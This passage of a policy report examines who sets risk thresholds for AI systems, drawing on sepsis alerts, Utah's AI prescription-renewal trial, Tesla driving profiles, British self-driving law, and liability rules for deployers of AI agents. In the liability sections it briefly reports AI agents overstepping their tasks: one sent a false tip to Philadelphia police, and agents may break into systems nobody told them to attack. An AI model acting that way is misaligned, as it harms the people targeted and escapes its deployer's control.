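| The patient had sepsis and the model raised no alert | 1,709 |
| The model raised an alert for sepsis that doctors had not treated promptly | 183 |

In about 88% of the hospital stays with an alert, the alert was a false alarm. Each false alarm takes a nurse or doctor away from someone else, so some of the harm falls on patients the model never flagged. Arguing over who should choose the threshold is of little use when the scores are so uninformative.

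Epic released a reworked model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. A 2024 study from Michigan found that Epic's predictions ranked patients correctly 87% of the time over the whole hospital stay, but only 53% of the time when the researchers excluded predictions made after a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill came from data showing that doctors were already worried. A risk committee should check for the same effect in a fraud agent, which may score well because it reads notes that a human analyst has already added to the account.

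The FDA has since both tightened and loosened its rules. In 2022 it indicated that software warning of a time-critical condition such as sepsis generally counts as a medical device, and in April 2024 it authorised one such device, the Sepsis ImmunoScore. In January 2026 it revised its guidance to exempt more software that advises clinicians from regulation. Sepsis alerts fit that exemption poorly, because a doctor in a hurry has little chance to check the basis for the alert.

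Since January 2025, a federal certification rule has also required suppliers of record systems to show hospitals how they developed and tested such models. In December 2025, the government proposed dropping it. No general US rule sets a minimum sensitivity for a hospital's alerts, so a hospital that wants to choose well has to do much of Wong and colleagues' work itself.

### Utah's special permission

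In Utah, an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for long-term conditions, in a trial that is meant to move in stages towards renewals that no doctor approves first. State and federal laws don't technically let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend particular rules for a limited time to test a product.

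The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows the AI to renew any of 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed the drug. The AI may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances.

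A patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks her prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health. It must pass complicated cases to a doctor, and either the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point.

For the trial's first 250 patients, a doctor checks each of the AI's renewals before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks each one afterwards. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

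These numbers are too small to rule out rare harms. If the doctors found no harmful renewals among the first 250 patients, and each patient counts as one independent case, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 cases without harm, it could still be as high as 0.24%. Fortune (2026) reports a founder's estimate that the system could serve tens of thousands of patients in its first year. Among 20,000 patients, a rate of 0.24% would mean 48 harmful renewals.

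The 250 patients also have to cover 192 drugs, an average of little more than one patient per drug. Fortune describes the first stage differently, as 250 renewals for each category of medication. That would be a much better test, but the agreement doesn't require it.

Some doctors objected strongly. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter in April calling on the state to suspend the trial. The state refused a day later, saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That answers the worry about the first stage but not the later ones. The American College of Physicians objected to any renewal without a doctor's review at the time, because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting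 worse.

Refusing renewals also does harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) cited an estimate that about 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to not taking medicine as prescribed, and a survey in which 22.1% of Utah adults had no primary care provider. People without a provider may go without their pills if a renewal system sends every doubtful case to a doctor. The estimate of deaths covers every reason for missing doses, though, and easier renewals would remove only some of those reasons.

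About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, but outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later.

### Tuning the renewal system

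Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, when the trial was still in its first stage. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| AI's decision | Doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Don't renew | Agreed | 193 |
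| Don't renew | Thought the AI too cautious | 87 |

A second doctor reviewed the 65 disputed renewals. In 97% of the cases where the AI recommended renewal, at least one of the two doctors found it appropriate. That figure is slightly biased in the system's favor, because a second doctor could overrule the first doctor's objection, but nobody rechecked the renewals the first doctor had approved. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent review.

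One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests in light of the 87. If the new setting added only those 87 approvals, the approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. But a looser setting would probably also approve some of the 193 requests that the doctors agreed the AI should not renew. The company would have to rerun the old cases at the new setting to find out how many.

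It's less clear who would have to approve the change. The agreement requires the Office's director to approve amendments to the company's proposal in writing, after consulting the state's licensing division. But the proposal refers only to "predetermined safety thresholds" for passing a case to a doctor and gives no numbers. The company could therefore argue that retuning the system doesn't amend the proposal, a question that a number in the agreement would have settled in advance. The Office would see a jump in approvals in the monthly reports, but only after patients had received the drugs.

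In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned surgery before every refill, and pass the case to a doctor if any answer was worrying. Patients would also need recent laboratory results and regular visits to a doctor. Setting caution drug by drug is more useful than applying one threshold to all 192 drugs, because a mistaken refill of a blood thinner can do far more harm than a mistaken refill of a vitamin.

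Changes to the trial included removing one drug, requiring outside validation of the company's data and adding new liability terms, according to slides from the State of Utah. The state has meanwhile approved more trials, including one described by the Utah Department of Commerce in which the company Legion's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs but must hand over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state added trials in acne care and physical therapy after childbirth in October 2026. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) names four companies with trials, including Doctronic. Doctronic's original 12-month term ended in late October, and the agreement allows the state to extend it once, by up to a year.

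Michelle Mello, a health law professor, anticipated this growth. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports her view that most drugs in Doctronic's trial are low-risk, but that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone first intended. A regulator can guard against this by requiring fresh evidence for each new group of drugs.

### What a patient's consent can do

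Patients in the Utah trial are told that they are dealing with AI and must consent to take part. In ordinary medicine, a patient who understands a treatment's risks can accept them, even when most people would refuse. She can also share her records or turn down care that her doctor recommends.

Consent doesn't excuse carelessness. In Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California (1963), California's highest court refused to enforce a form in which a hospital patient had given up the right to sue for negligence. Someone who needs treatment is in no position to bargain over the terms. A patient who accepts the risk that a properly chosen drug will upset her stomach hasn't agreed to let the company skip the check for drug interactions.

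The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found three clauses in Doctronic's terms of service that limited the company's liability: a statement that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", a denial of any doctor–patient relationship, and a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the other two clauses for renewals. It had already written into the agreement that injured users and third parties keep every legal remedy against the company.

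Patients also can't give a company permission to practise medicine. Their consent would not have made Doctronic's prescription renewals lawful, because licensing rules protect people who can't judge a prescriber's competence for themselves. Only the state could suspend its rules, and it did so for listed drugs and a limited time.

Within those limits, the Office left patients some choice. Doctronic would have to recommend that patients either share their full medical record or book a free video appointment, but they could decline both and say why. The Office considered requiring patients to do one or the other, but decided that the extra safety was modest because it had already excluded the drugs for which a record matters most. For the blood-clot drugs, however, it wanted laboratory results on file before any refill. Patients could therefore let the AI work from an incomplete record when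 the likely harm was small, but they couldn't waive the laboratory results when a mistake might cause a fatal bleed.

Insurance affects how much compensation a patient can recover, whatever she has signed. Doctronic says it holds a malpractice policy for its AI. The agreement requires the company to have adequate financial resources but doesn't mention insurance, so the company seems to have chosen the cover itself. Mello notes that courts have not settled whether a company behind such an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

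Consent also covers only the person who gives it. An unconscious patient can't agree to a hospital's sepsis threshold, and a patient who is able to agree can't do so for the others on the ward. Utah's drug list includes cyclobenzaprine, a muscle relaxant that can make people drowsy. A patient may accept the risk of drowsiness for herself, but she can't accept it for a cyclist she might hit while driving.

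### Rolling stops and Mad Max

The FDA reviews many devices before patients can use them. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), mostly acts after vehicles are on sale. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can press for a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. An owner can therefore use an aggressive setting long before any official has looked at it.

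Tesla's rolling stops are the clearest example. From October 2020, a test version of its Full Self-Driving software let cars roll through junctions where every road has a stop sign, instead of stopping completely. Tesla later offered profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive, and told drivers in the description of Assertive that the car might perform rolling stops. The car did so only at speeds up to 5.6 mph, on roads with speed limits of 30 mph or less, and when it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

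Those conditions all depend on the software noticing a pedestrian, and a complete stop is most valuable when it hasn't. Although the conditions sound careful and many human drivers do the same, the driver saved only a few seconds, while a person crossing the road carried the risk that the car had missed them.

NHTSA met Tesla twice in January 2022, and Tesla then recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled their rolling-stop feature with a software update. Tesla told the agency that it knew of no crashes or injuries from rolling stops. NHTSA acted on the conduct itself, without waiting for people to be hurt. This is important for rare but severe harms, because a few years without harm can easily be luck.

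In October 2025 Tesla introduced "Mad Max", the fastest of its current driving profiles. It added the slow Sloth profile at the same time, according to Insurance Business' *Tesla under scrutiny as it slips out 'Mad Max' driving mode*. Some drivers reported that Mad Max could exceed the speed limit.

NHTSA asked Tesla for information about its "Mad Max" driving profile and said that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving and for obeying traffic law (Shepardson, 2025, *US agency acts over reports of Tesla 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode*). *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (Claims Journal, 2025) also describes a wider investigation, opened earlier that month, into 2.9 million Teslas. The investigation covered 58 reports of traffic violations with the driving system in use, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Those reports concern the system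 in general and came before or around the launch of Mad Max, so they can't show how dangerous the profile is. No recall aimed at Mad Max appears to have followed, and Tesla's manual still lists the profile.

The agency is right that the driver is responsible, but that doesn't settle whether Tesla should offer the Mad Max profile. Fining the driver afterwards does little for someone the car has hit. Drivers were just as responsible in 2022, and the rolling-stop feature was still recalled. One possible difference is that a rolling stop breaks the law every time, while a car using Mad Max may not be speeding at a given moment. But if the profile regularly takes cars over the limit, the reasoning behind the 2022 recall applies to it too.

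The argument that the driver is responsible fails when there is no driver. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These notices create a record that the company, which chose the driving style, has to answer for, although a notice is milder than the fine a human driver would get.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

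Britain requires self-driving cars to be approved in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. "Safely" means to an acceptable standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. Ministers must publish safety principles that explain these requirements in detail.

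Under the Act, those principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make road safety in Great Britain better with those vehicles than without them. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised car drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives.

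A careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose human drivers as a whole cause 100 serious crashes over a given distance, and careful ones would cause 60. A self-driving fleet that caused 80 would make the roads safer if it replaced ordinary drivers, but it would fail a standard based on careful ones. Keeping it off the road would result in 20 more serious crashes. Bonnefon and colleagues, drawing on their surveys, raised the same worry about a strict rule that delays a useful technology.

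One reason to accept that drawback is that a pedestrian can't choose which cars to meet, and she may fairly object to a company putting a machine on the street that drives worse than the law expects of a person. Another is that the comparison with average drivers assumes the fleet replaces careful and careless drivers alike. If it mainly replaced professional drivers who are already careful, crashes could rise.

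The aim of better road safety overall is measured by the national total, which is also what Thoma's high-level chooser would consider when deciding whether cars should change lanes. That aim wouldn't by itself protect people on a particular street if the cars made that street more dangerous and others safer. The principles could require companies to report results by place and type of road user, so that an improvement for motorists doesn't hide a worse result for cyclists.

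Proving that a car meets the standard is difficult because deaths are rare. Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. A company would need about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a new fleet does better. A thousand cars each covering 50,000 miles a year would take 12 years to drive that far. Regulators will have to rely on less serious crashes, near misses and simulations, and will need to check that improvements on these measures predict fewer deaths.

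The Act does not yet govern the cars that people buy. The government gathered evidence on the safety principles between June and September 2025. It planned to allow small commercial services, such as driverless taxis, from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Even then, the authorisation scheme would not cover Tesla's system, because a driver has to supervise it. Its owner would therefore gain no immunity by choosing a fast profile.

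For cars covered by the Act, there is less room for an aggressive profile. If a company offered several driving styles, each would presumably have to be safe and lawful enough for authorisation. Owners could still choose a gentler ride. Like Gogoll and Müller's mandatory ethics setting, this requirement would prevent owners from making other people less safe for their own convenience, but it would apply to speed and following distance as well as to rare dilemmas.

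### Choosing for oneself and for strangers

In most of these cases, the people at risk have no say in the setting:

| System | Who bears most of the risk | Who chooses the setting | What limits the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | The patient | The maker | FDA authorisation |
| Insulin pump | The wearer | The wearer, usually with a doctor | A range the FDA has reviewed |
| Sepsis alert | Patients on the ward | The hospital | Mostly the hospital's own judgement |
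| Utah's renewals | The patient | The company | The state's terms and doctors' reviews |
| Tesla's profiles | People in the car and strangers | The driver, from Tesla's list | Traffic law and the threat of a recall |
| Self-driving car in Britain | People in the car and strangers | The company responsible for the car | Government authorisation, once in force |

The pump wearer gets the most freedom because both kinds of mistake hurt her, she can feel the results within hours, and she can change the target the same day. A patient at an eye clinic bears the risk too, but she wouldn't learn of a missed diagnosis for years. So bearing the risk is a weak reason to let someone choose unless they can also tell whether they chose well.

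When strangers bear the risk, the finance rules usually stop the person who would profit from a looser limit from setting it. Britain's Act does much the same. Tesla's drivers are the exception, since they can pick a faster profile that endangers both them and everyone around them. In medicine, protection is weakest for sepsis alerts, because the hospital chooses the threshold for people who can't object and no regulator has to approve it. Both products reached the public before anyone had decided that their settings needed approval.

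Like the hospital, the payment company chooses a threshold for people who don't know the threshold exists, and no authority checks it. As with insulin pumps, a regulator could let a customer choose within an approved range when the agent is protecting her own money. She shouldn't have the same choice when the agent flags money arriving in her account as possibly belonging to a defrauded pensioner.

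## What liability law leaves to the deployer

Where the law sets no limit on an agent's risk tolerance, the deployer chooses it, restrained mainly by the prospect of paying for any harm. The payment company is in this position. The strength of this restraint depends on what an injured person has to prove and whether the law compensates her kind of loss.

### How different rules move the threshold

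Under negligence, or fault-based liability, a company pays only if it was less careful than a reasonable company and this caused the harm. Suppose courts decided that a reasonable company freezes an account only when the true chance of fraud is at least 20%. A company with a 10% threshold would then be at fault, but it wouldn't owe money to every innocent customer whose account it froze. A customer whose account was frozen at a 12% chance of fraud could recover her $90, because a reasonable company would have left the account alone, but she couldn't if the chance was 35%, because a reasonable company would have frozen it too. The company would pay for exactly those freezes that cost more than they save, so it would raise its threshold to 20%.

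Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful, leads to the same 20% if every wronged customer claims. But the company, rather than the customer, bears the cost of reasonable mistakes, so it has more reason to improve the agent. Suppose a careful company wrongly freezes 500 accounts a year, and a better model costing $20,000 would halve that. Under strict liability, the model would save $25,000 in compensation and staff time, so the company would buy it. Under negligence, it would save only $2,500 in staff time, so the company wouldn't buy it unless a court would consider keeping the old model careless.

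A court can also set the wrong standard. If it required a 30% threshold, the company would still freeze accounts between 20% and 30% and compensate the innocent customers, because those freezes save more than they cost. If it accepted a 10% threshold, the company could freeze accounts between 10% and 20% without compensating anyone. Lax standards are therefore the greater danger here. Under either rule, the company would lower its threshold if few wronged customers claimed compensation.

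An employer also usually has to pay when an employee wrongfully harms someone at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. If the same principle applied to software, the payment company would be liable for every freeze that a competent analyst would not have made, however sensible the company's threshold was.

English law doesn't go that far, according to a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group, published in July 2026. The reason, as Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, is that an AI system isn't a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. Whittaker was one of the experts who supported the work. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. An organisation also remains responsible for duties it can't hand to anyone else, such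 as a National Health Service trust's duty to its patients, so a trust that uses a faulty sepsis alert can't escape liability by blaming the developer.

Replacing a human analyst with an agent could therefore make a claim harder to prove. The company is liable if its analyst was careless, but if an agent makes the same mistake, the claimant has to show that someone was careless in designing, testing or deploying it.

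### Autonomy as an excuse

Regulators and lawmakers have mostly rejected the argument that a deployer isn't responsible because the agent acted by itself. If the argument worked, a company could reduce its liability by supervising its agent less.

In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), issued in March, states that businesses are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed it. A business that breaks consumer law may have to compensate its customers and pay a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) presents a joint statement of 30 October by the CMA and three other regulators on how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

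The CMA and the UKJT are describing different kinds of law, which is why the CMA's comparison with employees seems to contradict the UKJT. Consumer law puts duties directly on the business, so it makes little difference whether a person or a program broke them, while negligence requires that somebody was careless. A customer misled by an agent may therefore have a stronger claim than a stranger harmed by one.

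In the United States, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson took a similar view on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson compared agents to tools and criticised language that treats them as people, which he saw as a way for companies to avoid liability. Ferguson doesn't think new laws are needed yet.

California has put the point into a statute, AB 316. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The payment company couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent froze the account on its own, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, or that its software supplier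 was to blame. AB 316 also creates no new right to sue.

The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that making creators liable is the best guarantee of safety. Existing law may not be enough to hold them liable. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human without anyone being liable.

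Two proposals in Congress would fill part of this gap. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would apply a fault standard, making developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. As Stanciuc describes them, both proposals target developers, so they would give a deployer little direct reason to choose a more cautious setting. But a developer facing such liability might narrow the range of settings it offers.

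### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on these questions concerned a small claim against Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied after travelling. Air Canada refused because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, didn't allow this.

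In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its website chatbot and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another.

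The tribunal held the airline responsible for the information on its website, but Moffatt still had to show carelessness, reliance on the answer and a loss. *Who Owns the Agent?* is therefore a little too broad in concluding that a company is responsible for whatever acts on its website. The tribunal also handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind courts.

The ruling's effect on a risk setting would depend on how many customers claim compensation. Suppose an airline can restrict its chatbot to linking to official policies, or let it answer freely and save C$2 in staff time per question, which comes to C$2 million on a million questions a year. If one free answer in 200 is wrong and costs the customer C$650, customers lose C$3.25 million. An airline that compensated them all would choose the restricted setting. If only one in 20 claimed, the airline would pay about C$160,000 and let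 the chatbot answer freely. Moffatt had kept a screenshot and pursued the claim for over a year, which few customers would do for C$650.

### Whether an aggressive setting proves fault

No court appears to have decided whether choosing an aggressive setting for an AI agent is itself evidence of negligence. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* notes that, when a chatbot makes a false statement, the UKJT would look at the careless acts that allowed it, such as decisions in design, testing and deployment. Choosing an agent's setting is a deployment decision, so the UKJT's approach suggests that an aggressive choice could be evidence of negligence.

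American courts often test for negligence with a formula from United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). Someone is careless if the precaution they skipped would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. By this test, the company would be careless to freeze 100 accounts that each have a 15% chance of fraud, because leaving them open would cost it $5,150 after savings in staff time and would spare innocent customers $7,650.

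The name of a setting is weak evidence of whether a deployer was negligent in choosing it. A shop that sells $5 downloads might reasonably choose a profile called "Maximize revenue", while a hospital could be negligent in choosing one called "Balanced". A deployer can still be negligent if every competitor uses the same setting. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), a US court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs carried them, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

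The closest recent case concerns a limit that a developer chose not to impose. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Florida and killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside a parked car. Her family's lawyers argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for certain highways but let drivers use it elsewhere. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver the rest, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. It isn't clear how much the missing limit mattered, because the lawyers also made other arguments and juries don't give reasons. But Tesla, which had decided where Autopilot could run, was still liable even though the driver was also at fault.

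To show that a setting was careless, a claimant needs to know who chose it, what else they considered and what they knew about the harm. Zweifel-Keegan reports Ferguson's remark that audit trails "tell the real story", and infers that companies will need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits the system enforced. The payment company's log should also record the agent's score for each frozen account, because without it nobody could tell the customer frozen at 12% from the one frozen at 35%.

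Companies have a reason not to keep written comparisons of money and injuries, because these can look terrible in court. In Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co. (1981), a California court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a car's fuel tank, citing evidence that managers had weighed injuries against profits and decided against cheap fixes. The economist W. Kip Viscusi later presented versions of a car-safety case to about 500 people eligible for jury service. They tended to punish a company more harshly when it had compared the cost of a repair with the value of the lives the repair would save. This result is discouraging because a careful deployer ought to make that comparison.

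Even so, a deployer probably gains little by avoiding the comparison. Courts ask what a reasonable company would have foreseen, so failing to test can itself be careless. The CMA warns that businesses may break the law if they don't take appropriate steps to train an agent or check that a supplier has done so, and it calls testing a crucial part of training. A claimant will also struggle to call the choice careless if the company's records show that it tested three thresholds, counted the customers who would miss rent and rejected the most profitable threshold for that reason, but records that list only the fraud losses avoided will help the claimant.

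A deployer might also be found at fault one day for using an agent that is too cautious. According to Whittaker, the UKJT thinks a professional could be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have. By the same reasoning, a clinic might have to justify using an agent that refers every doubtful case back to an overworked doctor.

### Strict liability and the EU's new directive

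The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes strict liability much more important for software. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the directive treats software as a product, and a company that develops an agent or sells it under its own brand as the manufacturer. The manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defect, even if it wasn't at fault, and no contract term can take away their right to compensation.

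The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of data that the victim didn't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. A pedestrian hit by a car with a dangerous driving profile could claim, but a customer whose account was frozen generally couldn't, unless the freeze caused a recognised psychological injury.

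It also puts most of the pressure on the manufacturer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can count as its new manufacturer, but choosing a setting within the range the developer allows probably isn't a substantial modification. The developer would then be liable for a defective range, while a deployer who chose the most dangerous setting would face only a negligence claim. A deployer that sells the agent under its own brand can't rely on this distinction.

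In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. National law would still have decided which losses counted, so the directive could have helped some people with financial losses. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

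Incidents involving AI agents have revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, says several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, are concerned about gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has said the existing AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. But the Act mainly regulates companies' conduct and doesn't give injured people a general right to compensation.

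In the UK, strict liability still applies mainly to physical products, and SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) notes that most standalone AI services fall outside it. The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes including software and AI, and letting courts presume a defect when evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. The Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is taking comments until 14 January 2027. Its main proposals would add compensation for lost data but don't mention purely financial loss.

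### People whom liability misses

Product liability excludes financial loss, and in negligence English courts generally compensate it only if the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. As an example of economic harm, HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* describes an AI that wrongly predicts a commodity's price and leads a company into a bad trade. If the company had paid for the prediction, it could rely on its contract, but a stranger who had only seen the figure would find it much harder to recover the loss.

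The pensioner's position is similar. In 2022 the Privy Council, whose judgments carry great weight in English courts, held that a bank owed no duty of care to the victims of a fraud that others carried out through its customer's accounts. So she probably couldn't sue a payment company for negligence, even if it set its threshold so high that it rarely caught a fraudster. Any protection she has comes mainly from the UK's rule on reimbursing fraud victims.

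US courts often draw the same line. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved out temporarily and local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses couldn't recover purely financial losses in negligence, because the gas company owed them no duty of care. AB 316 wouldn't change the result of a similar claim about an AI agent, since it stops defendants from blaming the AI but doesn't create a duty of care.

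Contracts can also stop customers from joining together to bring claims too small to be worth pursuing alone. In AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. The US Supreme Court let AT&T enforce a contract that required individual arbitration and barred class actions. A payment company with similar terms could wrongly freeze thousands of accounts and face only a few claims.

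Public enforcement can partly make up for this. The FTC can act against practices that cause consumers substantial injury they can't reasonably avoid, if the benefits don't outweigh the injury. It has long treated a small harm to many people as potentially substantial. But it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this general rule, so the threat is weaker than that of the CMA's fines, which can reach 10% of turnover.

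PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports a warning from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit that contracts between companies don't bind consumers or regulators. Such contracts can still weaken the deployer's incentive to avoid harm. If the supplier of the fraud model promised to cover every claim over wrongful freezes, the payment company would again bear only its own $10 and would want a threshold of 2.4%. The supplier would need to insist on a minimum threshold in return.

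Some victims can't identify the deployer. When an agent sends a false report or fills in a form, the recipient may see only an internet address or an invented name. The Philadelphia police learned where their false tip had come from only because Anthropic told them. Chains of agents make identification harder. The law firm Wiggin quotes the DRCF's warning that interactions between agents "may make it harder to establish responsibility". A deployer that expects to stay anonymous has little reason to worry about liability, whatever the legal standard. Requiring agents to carry an identifier traceable to the deployer would help victims identify honest companies, but criminals would remove it.

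Developers of general-purpose models are also unlikely to be liable in most circumstances, according to Whittaker, for uses of their models that nobody could foresee or that deployers didn't test enough. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, likewise finds essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for model developers. US courts may be more willing to hold suppliers liable in some areas. PYMNTS reports that job applicants accused the software company Workday of discrimination. The court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers using it, so Workday could be directly liable.

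### Insurers as setters of limits

A deployer worried about claims may buy insurance, and the insurer can then demand limits that no law requires. For example, it might cover a purchasing agent only if a person approves every payment above $10,000. Insurers have good reason to set such limits, because a cap makes the largest possible loss predictable and because they handle claims from many deployers.

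Insurers have begun to sell this kind of cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London for losses from faulty AI tools. It pays if a tool performs worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. This rewards testing and monitoring. But an agent that works as its deployer intended on an aggressive setting hasn't deteriorated, so this trigger would do little for the people it harms.

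Other insurers have moved to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for claims arising from any use of AI. A risk committee should therefore check that its policy covers the agent at its current risk setting. Without cover, a wealthy company has more reason to be careful because it would have to pay claims itself, but people harmed by a poor company's agent may get nothing.

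A similar problem arises if a deployer loosens a limit that its insurance policy requires. The insurer may refuse to pay, and the victim suffers for a change she knew nothing about. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 deals with this for self-driving cars. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victims first. It may then recover money from an owner who knowingly made software changes that the policy prohibited, which gives owners a reason not to make them.

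Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* raises the possibility of requiring deployers of some high-risk systems to carry insurance or pay into a compensation fund. A fund could help people harmed by agents that nobody can trace. But if every deployer paid the same amount, a reckless company would contribute no more than a careful one, so payments would have to depend on the setting or on past harm. Insurance would cover only harm for which the deployer is liable. If the company owes the pensioner nothing, its insurer has no reason to consider how the threshold affects her.

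### Whether liability adapts faster than rules

Defenders of liability argue that judges can respond to new technology sooner than lawmakers can. Lawmakers have to anticipate what agents will do, whereas judges can apply existing negligence law to settings nobody foresaw. SCL reports the UKJT's conclusion that English law can largely handle AI harm without a special liability regime, because courts can extend existing principles case by case. Moffatt's claim supports this, since the tribunal applied an old rule about careless statements to what a chatbot had said, 15 months after the conversation. The EU, by contrast, spent more than two years on a liability directive that it then abandoned.

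But a flexible negligence standard can still give a deployer very little guidance. Whittaker points out that very few AI liability cases have reached the courts. Many disputes end in private settlements, so other companies don't learn what threshold a court would accept. Serious cases also take years. The jury in the Benavides case reached its verdict more than six years after the crash, and by then Tesla had replaced the software many times.

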